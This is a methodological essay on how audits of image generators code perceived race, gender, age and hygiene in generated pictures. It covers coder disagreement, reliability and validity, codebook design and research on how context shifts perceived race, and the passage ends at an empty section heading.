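# Coding Sensitive Traits in Audits of Generative Models: Coder Subjectivity and Crowd Surveys

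## How audits code generated images, and where the judgment enters

An image generator, such as ChatGPT, Midjourney or Google's Gemini, turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. To audit one, researchers submit chosen prompts, collect a sample of the resulting pictures, and test the sample for bias, such as an excess of men among the "engineers". Before the researchers can count anything, people called coders must look at each picture and assign it to categories such as "female", "middle-aged" or "unclean". This step is called coding, and the coders follow a codebook of written definitions and examples.

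Coders of generated images can record only perceived traits, meaning what a viewer takes the depicted person to be, and viewers do not always agree. A researcher who is unsure of a photographed person's age or ethnicity can, at least in principle, ask that person, but there is no one to ask about a generated face.

### From prompt to claim

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) audited two commercial image generators, Gemini and GPT, using the prompt "a person, photorealistic" and three near-synonyms. Each generator received each prompt 400 times, producing 3,200 pictures in all. The repetition is necessary because a generator returns a different picture every time, so a single picture can't show how often a trait appears. If a trait's true share is 50%, the share in a sample of 400 pictures will typically be within about 2.5 percentage points of that figure, compared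 with 12.5 points for a sample of 16. More than 96% of Balestri's pictures showed what the paper calls a "default white" person. Gemini produced mostly women, while GPT produced mostly men.

A share becomes a claim of bias only against some reference. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey of the field, use "bias" for a measured disparity and "fairness" for a target that somebody has to defend, such as equal shares for every group or a match with real-world statistics. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, took the US census as their reference. They wrote 150 prompts naming an occupation, a place or a surname ("A person from Baltimore"), drew 100 pictures per prompt from each of three generators, and had an AI model, Gemini 2.5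 Flash, sort the faces by apparent race. To compare the result with the census they computed the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{x}|P(x)-Q(x)|,$$

where $P(x)$ is the share of pictures in category $x$ and $Q(x)$ the share of real people in it. The distance is 0 when the two distributions match and 1 when they do not overlap at all.

A hypothetical example shows how much measured bias can depend on the coder. Suppose the reference population is 60% White, 20% Hispanic, 12% Black and 8% Asian, and a coder labels the people in 100 generated pictures as 75 White, 5 Hispanic, 10 Black and 10 Asian. The distance from the reference population is ½(0.15 + 0.15 + 0.02 + 0.02) = 0.17. If a second coder labels ten of the "White" figures as Hispanic instead, the distance for the same pictures is 0.07, a drop of more than half.

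Two members of the Virginia team coded 300 of the pictures by hand as a check. They agreed well overall but disagreed significantly over who looked Hispanic, and Gemini tended to choose "Hispanic" for faces that the humans had coded as White. Mucher and colleagues concluded that race has no possible ground truth in generated images, and they warn that the Hispanic codes limit the accuracy of their distances. Two of their three generators scored 0.310 and 0.312, which is too close to rank them with confidence when one category is so unstable.

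Automated coding still depends on human judgment, because someone has to check the software against a standard. The benchmark *BiasIG* (2026) compared candidate models with the labels of ten trained annotators of mixed backgrounds and treated those labels as ground truth. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) was more cautious. It audited 51,300 faces from 27 generators for attractiveness, using automated scores for the whole set and 550 human raters for a subset, and treated both as records of particular standards of beauty. The two measures disagreed about whether Midjourney's beauty bias shrank or grew over three successive versions. Generated faces lost most of their advantage over photographs of real people in the automated scores (from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations), but their advantage grew in the human ratings, from 0.97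 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale.

### "Draw an Ugly Person"

In many smaller audits, the authors code the images themselves. Kwon, Yun and colleagues (2025) did this in *Draw an Ugly Person*, a study from the South Korean university KAIST on how generators depict ugliness. They are unusually frank about what this implies. They first asked ChatGPT twelve times for 15 values or characteristics associated with the word "ugly". From the 180 answers, they kept the 13 most common, including arrogant, cruel, dishonest, neglectful, grotesque, asymmetrical and decaying.

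Each of the 13 adjectives went into three prompts. Prompt A was, for example, "Draw an arrogant person." Prompt B replaced the adjective with its antonym, such as "humble" for "arrogant". Prompt C repeated prompt A but opened with "Within the context of ugliness (however you define it)". The authors ran every prompt on ChatGPT, Grok, Midjourney and Gemini between 7 and 10 April 2025 and took four pictures each time. This gave 624 pictures, with 208 per prompt type and 16 per adjective for each prompt type.

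The four authors then coded every picture for perceived gender, age, ethnicity, hygiene and clothing. They worked independently and cross-checked the results afterwards. They say they did the coding themselves because of time constraints.

Their main finding is that the generators associate ugliness with old white men. Under Prompt A, most adjectives produced mostly male figures, and middle age was the most common age for about half of them. Adding the context of ugliness made the figures older. For "arrogant," young adults fell from 11 of the 16 figures to 3, and seniors rose from 1 to 5. With so few pictures per adjective, many smaller differences could be due to chance, though the drop from 11 to 3 probably is not. The antonyms produced almost all young adults, and seven of the 13 produced mostly women.

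The most surprising part of the argument rests on the ethnicity codes. Kwon and colleagues counted only 14 people of color in the 208 pictures from Prompt A. Under Prompt C, every cruel, intolerant or selfish person was coded as white. The antonyms produced more variety, and for about half of them, white figures made up less than half of the pictures. Kwon and colleagues call this a paradoxical bias and suggest two causes. One is training data with too many white men. The other is later adjustments by developers, who avoid linking minorities with negative traits and so shift those traits to the majority. Their data are not enough to separate the two causes.

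The KAIST researchers based their categories on those of the US Census Bureau and Directive No. 15 of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the racial and ethnic categories that US federal agencies use. The official text in the Federal Register (2024) lists seven categories, which it describes as socio-political constructs: White, Black or African American, Asian, Hispanic or Latino, American Indian or Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and Middle Eastern or North African, which was added in 2024. The KAIST list adapts these, using "European" for White, "African" for Black, "Latin American" for Hispanic and a general "Indigenous" category, and adds codes for mixed and uncertain cases. The researchers then merged all the codes into White, people of color and uncertain.

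The federal categories exist mainly for people to describe themselves. According to JD Supra (2024), in *OMB Announced Finalized Overhaul to Federal Race & Ethnicity Data Collection Standards*, agencies should collect self-reports wherever possible, and an observer's "best judgement" is one of the fallbacks. Generated figures can't report their own race, so an audit has to rely on observers. The White/people of color split also depends on the distinction between "European" and "Latin American", which gave the Virginia coders trouble. If other viewers recoded one in ten of the remaining 194 Prompt A figures as people of color, the count would rise from 14 to 33, but white figures would still be by far the largest group. So the broad finding that white is the default looks fairly safe, but comparisons based on a handful of pictures don't.

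Hygiene takes more judgment to code. The authors sorted figures into clean, neutral and unclean by visual signs, but name only two: holes in clothing and trash in the surroundings. Under Prompt A, most adjectives produced people with average hygiene, but "decaying," "grotesque" and "neglectful" produced unclean people. Under Prompt C, the adjectives that had produced average hygiene split almost evenly between average and unclean, while no antonym produced unclean people. The authors conclude that the generators link ugliness with dirt, though not as an essential part of it. Clothing varied with the adjective (arrogant and dishonest people often wore formal clothes) and hardly changed when ugliness was added to the prompt.

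Holes in a pair of trousers can mean poverty, hard work or fashion, and trash on a street shows only that the street is dirty. The researchers included hygiene and clothing to gain some insight into the socio-economic side of the pictures, which adds a second inference, from hygiene and clothing to socio-economic status. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that this kind of inference is unreliable. Sixty women living in Britain rated 1,200 generated pictures, with three women rating each picture. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they reached 0.765 for skin tone and only 0.234 for socio-economic status. Dinkar's team did not ask about ethnicity because, in their view, nobody can infer it from a picture.

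No comparable number exists for the KAIST codes. If all four authors coded all five attributes of all 624 pictures, they made 12,480 judgments. They published only the counts they settled on, without an agreement statistic, the usual measure of how far coders agree beyond chance. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the four nearly always agreed about hygiene or disagreed on half the pictures.

In their limitations section, Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that traits such as cleanliness and ethnicity depend on context and may carry different cultural or personal connotations, even with several coders. They propose surveys or crowd-sourced evaluations across culturally diverse populations. They had also worried that English prompts might bring in Western ideas of ugliness, so they ran follow-up trials in Korean and Spanish, which produced largely the same images. These trials are useful for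 understanding the generators, but they don't address the subjectivity of the coding, because the same four people still judged the images.

### Two kinds of error

Whether four coders are enough depends on which kind of error they make. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, illustrate two kinds with measurements of a person's height. Ruler readings vary because of the angle or carelessness, but if the ruler is accurate, the average of many readings approaches the true height. On dating websites, both men and women exaggerate their height, men more often and by more, so collecting more profiles will not bring the average down.

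Random error is variation between judgments that has no consistent direction and shrinks when researchers average them. Interpretive bias is a systematic shift in the codes that comes from the coders' shared background or assumptions. Reliability is how far repeated judgments of the same picture give the same result, and validity is how far the codes capture what the researchers say they capture. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) treats random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity.

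Take a picture of a young man in ripped jeans, and a cleanliness scale from 1 (filthy) to 5 (spotless). Four coders from one laboratory, all of whom read holes as a sign of neglect, give him 2, 3, 2 and 1. Suppose the audit is meant to speak for a population in which ripped jeans are ordinary fashion, and whose average answer would be 3. In symbols, the score that coder $j$ gives to picture $i$ is

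$$c_{ij}=t_i+b_i+e_{ij},$$

where $t_i$ is the score the audit is meant to record (here 3), $b_i$ is the shift the coders share, and $e_{ij}$ is the individual wobble. The four scores average 2, and they scatter around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.8. Averaging over $k$ independent coders divides the scatter by $\sqrt{k}$, which leaves an uncertainty of about 0.4 for four coders and 0.2 for sixteen. The missing point stays missing however many like-minded coders join. If the team repeated the exercise next month and got 2 again, its codes would be reliable and still not valid.

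For height, $t_i$ is a fact about a person's body, but the man in the jeans is a generated figure who doesn't exist, so his $t_i$ is whatever the auditors decide to measure, such as the average answer of adults in a certain country. They must decide this before anyone can call a code wrong. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) make the general point that abstract concepts lack directly observable labels on which everyone agrees, so researchers have no answer key and must gather several kinds of evidence that their measurements are valid.

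Interpretive bias affects some results more than others. If the KAIST coders were equally strict about dirt under Prompt A and Prompt C, the difference between the two prompts would largely hold. Alvero and colleagues use this logic when they compare generated faces with photographs within each racial group, which removes any constant tendency of a measure to favor one group. A bias that varies with the picture, however, can distort the comparison. Prompt C produced older figures, so if the coders were quicker to see an old face as unkempt, some of the added "uncleanliness" would reflect age. The coders' expectations could have a similar effect, since they wrote the prompts themselves and describe no step that hid the prompt from them while they coded.

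Auditors have two main ways to improve on a single coder's judgment. In a multiple-coder review, two or more coders judge the same images independently, then compare and settle their differences, which is roughly the method in the KAIST paper. In a crowd survey, many respondents from outside the research team, recruited from one or more populations, judge the images. A survey involves more people, but adding respondents reduces only random error. If a thousand respondents all read ripped jeans as neglect, their rating of 2 for the young man would be precise but still biased. For each method, the question is therefore whether it reduces random error or interpretive bias, and under what conditions.

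## Deciding what a code records and writing the codebook

Adding coders can't fix an audit if the researchers haven't decided what they are measuring. Wallach and colleagues divide measurement into four levels. Researchers start with a loose background concept, such as "hygiene", and narrow it to an explicit definition, the "systematized concept". From the definition they build instruments, such as a codebook and rules for adding up the codes, and they apply these to the pictures to get measurements. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the loose concept to the instrument. Annotators then have to rely on their own understandings of the word, which may contradict each other.

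### What "ethnicity" can mean

Suppose an auditor asks a generator for a portrait of a Lebanese woman and gets a light-skinned woman with dark hair. The auditor could code her as Lebanese based on the prompt. The auditor could instead code how a typical viewer in a specified population, such as U.S. adults, would classify her, or record only her visible features, such as skin tone and hair color.

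Each choice needs a different check. For requested ethnicity, the auditor only has to look at the prompt log. But the log doesn't show whether the generator complied, and neutral prompts such as "Draw an arrogant person" don't request an ethnicity. Perceived ethnicity is a claim about how a particular population sees the images, so the auditor has to survey a sample of that population. Agreement among four coders isn't enough. For visible features, the auditor can test whether trained coders record the same thing when they work independently with the same definitions, and perhaps a color chart such as the Monk skin tone scale.

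Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, borrow finer distinctions from sociology between a person's own racial identity, the box the person ticks on a form, the race other people see, the race the person believes others see, and physical features. Only the race others see and the physical features apply to a generated figure. Hanna and colleagues also match measures to research questions, pairing race judged from appearance alone with racial profiling and discrimination in public places. That makes perceived ethnicity the better measure for an audit like the KAIST study of ugliness, since viewers can learn from a picture to associate a group with cruelty or dirt only if they recognize the group. Skin tone is better for testing whether a generator lightens people's skin.

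Coders from different populations can classify the same person differently. Maghbouleh, Schachter and Flores (2022), in *Middle Eastern and North African Americans may not be perceived*, showed invented profiles to 421 White and 333 Middle Eastern adults in the United States. Each respondent classified ten profiles as White, Black, or Middle Eastern or North African (MENA). The researchers randomly varied the name, religion, language, occupation, skin color and ancestry. Ancestry had the largest effect. Compared with fully European ancestry, fully Arab ancestry made a MENA classification 51 percentage points more likely among Middle Eastern respondents and 36 points more likely among White ones. White respondents associated only medium skin tones with the MENA category, while Middle Eastern respondents also associated light tones with it. A generated portrait usually comes without a name,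 language or stated ancestry, so coders have to rely on appearance, and these two groups interpreted skin color differently.

### Category schemes and what they merge

An auditor who codes perceived ethnicity also has to choose the categories. Many audits borrow those of the US government, which have changed twice since 1977. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), the original scheme had four races and a separate question about Hispanic origin. The 1997 version separated Pacific Islanders from Asians. The 2024 version added the MENA category and combined race and ethnicity into a single question.

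Before 2024, federal statistics counted people of MENA descent as White. In a second experiment by Maghbouleh and colleagues, 80% of the Middle Eastern respondents who had no MENA option chose White. When the form offered the option, 88% of people of MENA descent chose it, NPR Illinois (2022) reported. Merging the two categories therefore hides the smaller group and inflates the count of the larger one. If an audit of 200 figures finds 130 who look European, 30 who look MENA and 40 others, the "White" share is 65% if the MENA-looking figures are left out and 80% if they are included. Any codebook that reduces ethnicity to White and people of color, as the KAIST one did, needs a written rule for coding MENA-looking figures.

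The 2024 standard also requires agencies to collect detailed answers beneath the broad categories (Census Bureau, 2024). Auditors can do the same by recording detailed codes and merging them only in the analysis, so that readers can undo the merging. They may need to merge codes to compare their figures with official statistics. The Office of Management and Budget (2026) has given agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans for the new categories, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that officials were considering not using the categories at all. The Census Bureau has already dropped them from its 2027 American Community Survey, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*.

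Other schemes divide people differently. Face photo datasets for testing software often use the categories Black, White, East Asian and South Asian. This separates Koreans from Indians, whom the US scheme groups together as Asian, but leaves no place for Indigenous Americans and no obvious one for Middle Easterners. Brazil's census includes *parda* (brown), which has no US equivalent. Auditors who want to know what Brazilian viewers see should use categories that Brazilians use, even though this makes the results harder to compare with a US audit.

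### The same labels on different faces

Datasets can use the same category names but assign them by different rules. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested this with the face photo datasets BFW, FairFace, LAOFIW and RFW. All four sort people into Black, White, Asian and South Asian, once FairFace's two Asian groups are combined. They reasoned that a classifier trained on one dataset would learn the rules behind its labels. For each dataset, they trained a classifier on 80% of the faces, then tested it on the remaining 20% and on the other three datasets.

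| Collection used for training | Accuracy on its own remaining faces | Average accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| RFW | 93.0% | 80.8% |

The classifiers might have disagreed because they were trained on different faces. To test this, Khan and Fu split each collection into thirds and trained a new classifier on each third. Despite having far less training data, classifiers from the same collection usually agreed with one another more than the four original classifiers did. On FairFace's pictures, for example, their average Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.596, against 0.549 for the original four. LAOFIW was the exception. Khan and Fu conclude that the collections have conflicting rules. That is plausible, but the test can't fully separate the two explanations, because thirds of one collection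 share a source of photographs as well as a set of labels.

Agreement also varied by category. It was highest for Black (0.78) and Asian (0.73), and lower for South Asian (0.645) and White (0.615). The low agreement on White matters for audits of image generators, whose main finding is often the share of White figures. Khan and Fu also collected 27 to 49 faces from each of eight ethnic groups. The classifiers agreed almost perfectly about Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94), but much less about Ethiopians (0.58), Sardinians (0.49), Filipinos (0.47) and Balochis, from western South Asia (0.35). They infer that the labels partly encode stereotypes, so people who don't look typical of a category are labeled inconsistently. In the two collections with several photographs per person, the disagreement was concentrated on particular people, which random error would not produce.

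A codebook's examples should come from the edges of each category. Coders learn little about "White" from a picture of a blond Icelander, but they need to know how to code a figure who could be Sardinian, Lebanese or Mexican.

### When coders cannot tell

A codebook can require coders to choose a category or let them answer "uncertain". If coders must choose, every picture gets a label, but nobody can tell afterwards which labels were guesses. An "uncertain" option records the doubt, but the auditor then has to decide how to count those answers.

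Kwon and colleagues let coders mark gender as undefined, and their results for "grotesque" people show how much the treatment of undefined figures can affect a finding. Under Prompt A, they coded 12 figures as male, 3 as female and 1 as undefined. With the context of ugliness added, the counts were 6, 2 and 8. The male share fell from 75% to 38% of all 16 figures, but only from 80% to 75% of those with a definite gender. If coders had been forced to assign the eight undefined figures a gender, the male share could have been anywhere from 38% to 88%.

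Coders can be uncertain because a figure has its back to the viewer, or because its face is clearly visible but could pass for either Latin American or southern European. Döring, Le and Shevtsova (2026), who published a codebook for AI-generated images, use a single "not codable" code for each trait. The auditor would learn more from separate codes for "not visible" and "ambiguous", because ambiguity is itself a finding about the picture. For ambiguous figures, coders could also give a best guess. The auditor can then report the results with and without the guesses, and a cautious coder who often answers "ambiguous" distorts the comparison less.

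### Comparing pictures without labeling people

Some researchers avoid labeling people altogether. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) audited Dall·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion by comparing pictures with each other.

The team began with prompts such as "Photo portrait of a Black woman at work", combining 17 phrases for ethnicity with four for gender. The 68 prompts gave 2,040 pictures across the three generators. A vision model turned each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures had similar lists, and an algorithm used the lists to group the pictures into 24 clusters. The team then generated pictures for 146 occupations without mentioning gender or ethnicity and assigned each picture to one of the clusters.

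About 40% of the occupation pictures fell into one cluster, made up mostly of pictures from prompts for white men or white people of unspecified gender. In the fifth of occupations with the largest share of Black workers, Black people held 22.1% of the jobs on average. Only 4.5% of Dall·E 2's pictures for these occupations fell into clusters in which "Black" was a prominent prompt phrase, compared with 16.8% for the older Stable Diffusion.

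No one had to decide who looked Hispanic, the question that divided the coders in the Virginia study. But an auditor can't use the method to find out how many of the figures would look Black to a viewer. One of the "Black" clusters also contains many pictures from prompts for multiracial people and Pacific Islanders, so its share can be compared only roughly with the share of Black workers. The reference pictures also come from the generators under audit. If a generator draws "Latinx" people as white, pictures from prompts for Latinx and white people will end up in the same cluster, as partly happened in the largest one. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that the vision model has its own biases and that their terms reflect a North American view of ethnicity.

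In an older dispute on this question, Benthall and Haynes (2018) warned in *Racial categories in machine learning* that even fair uses of racial categories reify them, making a social convention look like a fact of nature. They proposed "race-like" groups that software would find in patterns of segregation. Hanna and colleagues object that race affects people's lives even though societies invented it, and that people will interpret race-like groups as race anyway. Their objection also limits the use of clusters in an audit. Auditors can use clusters to rank generators by how varied their pictures are, but they need evidence about what viewers see to claim that viewers will see ugliness as white.

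### Rewriting a hygiene code

"Cleanliness" is as ambiguous as "ethnicity". Dirt on skin, worn clothes, a littered room and signs of poverty are different things, and a figure can show any one of them without the others. A well-paid mechanic, for example, may have oil on his hands. Coders can check for dirt by zooming in on the face and hands, but they need a definition of damage to code worn clothes. Litter is part of the setting, so they have to look behind the figure.

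Poverty is harder to code because it isn't visible. Jacobs and Wallach use socioeconomic status as an example of something researchers must infer from other facts, such as income, wealth, education and occupation. Even a person's exact income can be misleading, since an artist may earn little but own a lot. A picture rarely shows any of this reliably, so an audit can record only whether viewers in a named population think the figure looks poor. That question belongs in a survey and should be kept out of a hygiene code.

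The table splits the KAIST team's three-level hygiene code into four observable items and one overall impression. Coders answer each observable item with "yes", "no" or "cannot be seen".

| Item | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt on skin | Mud, soot, grease or food on the face, hands or other bare skin | Shadows, scars, freckles, tattoos |
| Dirt on clothing | Stains, mud, dust | Printed patterns, faded dye |
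| Damaged clothing | Holes, tears and frayed edges, including jeans sold that way | Creases, loose fit |
| Litter or dirt in the setting | Trash on the ground, spilled food, mold | Clutter, such as books or tools |
| Overall impression | "How clean does this person look to you?", from 1 (filthy) to 5 (spotless) | |

The right-hand column follows the advice of Wallach and colleagues to give annotators counterexamples as well as examples. The setting has its own item because bias can also appear in objects and backgrounds, as *Context Matters* (Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out about gender. The codebook omits untidy hair because coders who rarely see locs or tightly coiled hair might mark them as unkempt, which would build a racial bias into the code.

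The codebook must also state how the items combine. Here, coders classify a figure as dirty if they find dirt on the skin or clothing, as not dirty if they can see both and find none, and as not codable otherwise. Damaged clothing and litter do not affect this code. For example, a man with a clean face and a clean shirt might stand on a littered street in ripped jeans. Both of the signs that the KAIST team names would suggest that he is "unclean". With the new items, coders record the damage and litter but code him as not dirty.

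This can change what an audit finds. Suppose an audit has 16 pictures for each of two prompts, and under the old code the number of unclean figures rises from 4 to 9 when the prompt mentions ugliness. Under the new items, dirty figures might rise only from 3 to 4, while littered settings rise from 1 to 7. Most of the change would then be in the settings. That bias would still be worth reporting, but the claim that the generator draws ugly people as dirty would be much weaker.

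The overall impression is meant to catch what the checklist items miss, such as greasy hair or a general air of neglect. Coders should rate it before they fill in the checklist, or different people should rate it, because someone who has just searched a picture for stains will probably judge the picture more harshly. The auditor should not average this rating with the checklist items, since it records a viewer's reaction while the items record what is in the picture.

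Splitting a code doesn't guarantee that coders will agree. Döring's team took a similar approach to gender stereotypes, with separate yes/no items for whether a woman looked sexualized, smiled, had long hair or wore a dress or skirt. Two trained coders tested the codebook on 60 images. On a statistic where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.93 for sexualized appearance and 0.86 for smiling, although smiling seems to need less interpretation. The two coders may have shared an idea of what "sexualized" means.

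### What counts as evidence of validity

Agreement between coders is evidence of reliability, but validity needs other evidence. Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of validity and treat it as a matter of degree. The easiest to check is face validity, which is whether the results look plausible. If half the figures coded as dirty look spotless, there is a problem with the coding, but plausible results are only weak evidence of validity.

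A definition has content validity if it covers everything that belongs to the concept and nothing else. The KAIST hygiene code has weak content validity because it counts trash in the surroundings. People outside the laboratory are often better at spotting such problems. Wallach and colleagues give the example of a measure of demeaning text that left out calling disabled people "inspirational", a gap that members of the group could point out. This is a practical reason to write the definition down before building the instrument, since a person who has worn secondhand clothes all her life can argue much more easily with a one-page definition of "unclean" than with a spreadsheet of codes.

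The codes can also be checked against another measure of the same trait. If the dirt items work, figures coded as dirty should get lower cleanliness ratings in a survey of the target population. Such agreement, called convergent validity, is only useful evidence if the other measure is sound. Jacobs and Wallach warn that two scores for the risk of reoffending may agree because both use arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Similarly, two laboratories' codes could agree because both wrongly count holes as dirt.

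Discriminant validity means that the code does not also pick up some other trait. An auditor could edit a set of pictures so that only the person's apparent age changes, then give each version to different coders. If the coders find more dirt on the older faces, the code is partly measuring age. This may be the most useful test for the KAIST study, where Prompt C also produced older figures.

The auditor can also test predictions. Prompts for people "covered in mud" should produce more figures coded as dirty than prompts for people "fresh from the shower". A code that fails such an easy test is probably useless, unless the generator ignored the prompt, so the auditor should check the images before faulting the codebook. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish predictive validity, which concerns related facts outside the measure, from hypothesis validity, which concerns established ideas about the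 concept, though they say the line between them is not always clear.

The last aspect, consequential validity, concerns what happens when people use the measurements. If auditors label everyone in torn clothes "unclean", they repeat the association between poverty and dirt that they may have wanted to criticize. Developers who then train a generator to avoid "unclean" figures could end up removing poor people from its pictures.

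## Why people see different traits in the same image

Two coders can follow the same codebook and still record different traits, because people judge each part of a picture using the whole picture and their existing beliefs. A suit can affect which race a viewer sees in a face, and the residents of a street can affect how littered it seems. Some of these influences affect nearly everyone, so a more varied set of coders would help only with those that depend on the viewer's background.

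### Clothes and perceived race

In *Looking the Part*, Freeman, Penner and colleagues (2011) tested whether clothes change the race people see. They morphed 16 computer-generated faces in 13 stages from White to Black and added either business clothes or a janitor's uniform. In the first experiment, 34 undergraduates, 26 of them White, pressed a key for "White" or "Black" as quickly and accurately as they could. In the second, 21 undergraduates answered with a mouse while software tracked their hand movements.

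The janitor's uniform made "Black" answers slightly more likely in both experiments. Logistic regression measured each influence as a change in log-odds, where 0 means even odds. In the first experiment, going from the most White to the most Black face raised the log-odds of a "Black" answer by 13.47, and swapping business clothes for the uniform raised them by 0.18. In the second, the increases were 18.05 and 0.26. The 13 faces are separated by 12 steps, so each step raised the log-odds by about 1.1 in the first experiment, roughly six times as much as the uniform did. For a face that viewers call Black about half the time, the uniform would raise that share from 48% to 52% in the first experiment and from 47% to 53% in the second.

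Both results only just reached statistical significance, the samples were small, and the second experiment used the same faces as the first. The true effect could easily be half or twice as large as the one measured.

Clothing mattered most when the face was racially ambiguous. Freeman and colleagues attribute this to stereotypes that associate both janitors and Black Americans with low status, so a janitor's uniform can make viewers more likely to see an ambiguous face as Black. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, because a small shift in log-odds barely changes the answers of a viewer who is 99% certain to answer "White", while the same shift changes an undecided viewer's answers by several percentage points. Under either explanation, an audit's codes are most at risk for figures who were already hard to classify.

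When students clicked "White" for a face above a janitor's uniform, their mouse paths tended to drift slightly toward "Black" on the way, a hesitation that their answers alone did not show. The researchers acknowledge that status may not be the cause. The uniform could have worked through stereotypes about intelligence, pay or who does "dirty work". If the stereotype about dirty work was responsible, visible dirt might also shift a figure's perceived race, but this is a guess because none of the faces in the experiments were dirty.

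Background scenes can have a similar effect. In Freeman, Ma and colleagues (2013), *Influences of culture and visual context on real-time social categorization*, American and Chinese participants classified faces on a White-to-Asian scale in front of American, neutral or Chinese scenes. American scenes made "White" answers more likely, and Chinese scenes made "Asian" answers more likely. The scene began to influence hand movements earlier among the Chinese participants. Image generators usually produce a background along with the person, so coders in an audit may assign a different ethnicity to a figure in front of a pagoda than to the same figure in front of a diner.

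Expectations affect how people judge skin tone as well as ethnicity, even though skin tone seems safer to code. In *Hearing in color*, Lyngs, Cohen and colleagues showed people in Natal, Brazil, faces of identical brightness. Participants saw faces as darker when they had Black rather than White features, and also when they were paired with a low-status accent. Rejón, who compared human and automated coding of skin color in Mexico, notes that hair, lips and gender can also make skin seem lighter or darker. Comparing the skin with a printed color chart should reduce this problem, but coders still see the face while they do it.

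Sardoschau found in Brazilian labor data that university graduates were 10 percentage points more likely to be perceived as White than other people with the same skin tone. That effect is larger than the effect of the janitor's uniform, but the people judging race in the Brazilian data could know much more about a person than a picture shows. Earlier research had also linked economic scarcity to the perception of race. PsyPost (2023) reported on an online experiment that found no such link in Brazil in the first half of 2021, when many people had lost income.

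These experiments mean that the clothing, hygiene and ethnicity codes for one picture are not independent measurements. If an audit finds that figures of color wear shabbier clothes than white figures, the generator may have drawn them that way. But coders may also have coded some ambiguous faces as "people of color" partly because of the clothes, which would produce the same result.

The risk is greater for such cross-comparisons than for overall counts. In the KAIST study of ugliness, Kwon and colleagues coded 208 figures for their first prompt. Suppose 40 of them were racially ambiguous and all 40 wore a janitor's uniform instead of a suit. An effect of the size found in *Looking the Part* would change two or three of the codes. That would barely affect the finding that most figures are white, but the study counted only 14 people of color, so it could noticeably change any statement about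 how those 14 were dressed.

Auditors can reduce the problem by hiding part of each image. In *Who Differentiates by Skin Color?*, Torres, Salgado and colleagues (2019) hid the hair and facial features in photographs of Chilean students and had 32 students rate the altered photographs, to measure how much status the clothes alone conveyed. An audit could have some coders judge clothing with the face masked and others judge ethnicity from the face alone.

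If an audit is supposed to report which ethnicity the public would perceive, masking can give the wrong result. Ordinary viewers see the whole picture, so the influence of a suit is part of what the audit should measure. In that case the auditor should code ethnicity from the full picture and use masked versions only to test whether ethnicity and clothing are really linked.

### Where different societies draw the lines

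The cues discussed so far affect Americans and Brazilians in similar ways, but the two groups differ more in the rules they use to assign a face to a racial category. *To Be or Not to Be (Black or Multiracial or White)* (Chen, de Paula Couto and colleagues, 2017) compared the two countries in three experiments. In the first, information about a person's ancestry changed how Americans classified that person but had no effect on Brazilians' classifications. In the second, Brazilians relied more on skin tone and Americans relied more on other facial features. In the third, which examined motives, a threat to the racial hierarchy led Americans to draw the line between Black and White more strictly but did not have this effect on Brazilians.

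The first result fits the American experiment by Maghbouleh and colleagues, in which ancestry mattered more than any other information. It also gives auditors a reason to hide prompts from their coders. Coders who know the prompt was for "a Lebanese woman" have information very similar to ancestry, which American coders would probably use more than Brazilian coders would.

The second result could change the verdict on a generator. Suppose a generator responds to requests for Black people by darkening the skin of faces with typically European features. Brazilian viewers would give more weight to the skin and American viewers to the features, so they could disagree about whether the generator had done what the user asked. Neither group would be making a mistake. (Surveys across regions have also found differences in how people code skin tone itself, which a later section takes up.)

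It would be wrong to treat Latin America as a single alternative to the United States. Telles and Paschel (2014), in *Who Is Black, White, or Mixed Race?*, used nationally representative surveys from Brazil, Colombia, Panama and the Dominican Republic. Among people with the darkest skin, the share who identified as black ranged from 50% in the Dominican Republic to 90% in Panama. Social status also worked differently in each country:

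| Country | How higher-status people tended to identify |
|---|---|
| Brazil | More often as white, and also more often as black |
| Colombia | More often as *mestizo* (mixed) |
| Dominican Republic | In darker categories |
| Panama | No difference by status |

The respondents answered about themselves, and people may classify strangers by different rules. Still, an auditor who recruits "Latin American respondents" and averages their answers is probably mixing several sets of rules.

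Viewers can also differ within one country. In the main part of the Chilean study, 271 students from a vocational training center and a highly selective university each placed 30 people, out of a set of 120, on a ladder of social status. Other students had already matched the skin of all 120 people to a palette of eleven tones. On average, raters gave lower status to people with darker skin, even after Torres and colleagues allowed for clothing, attractiveness and other influences. But low-status raters did not use skin color as a sign of status, while middle-status raters did, and high-status raters relied on it even more.

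The researchers suggest that wealthy Chileans mostly know other light-skinned people, so they take dark skin as a sign that someone comes from elsewhere. Whatever the cause, this difference in perception is an example of interpretive bias. Four coders from a selective university could all associate dark skin with poverty and agree with one another almost perfectly, without learning that students at the training center don't make that association.

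### Litter, streets and cleanliness

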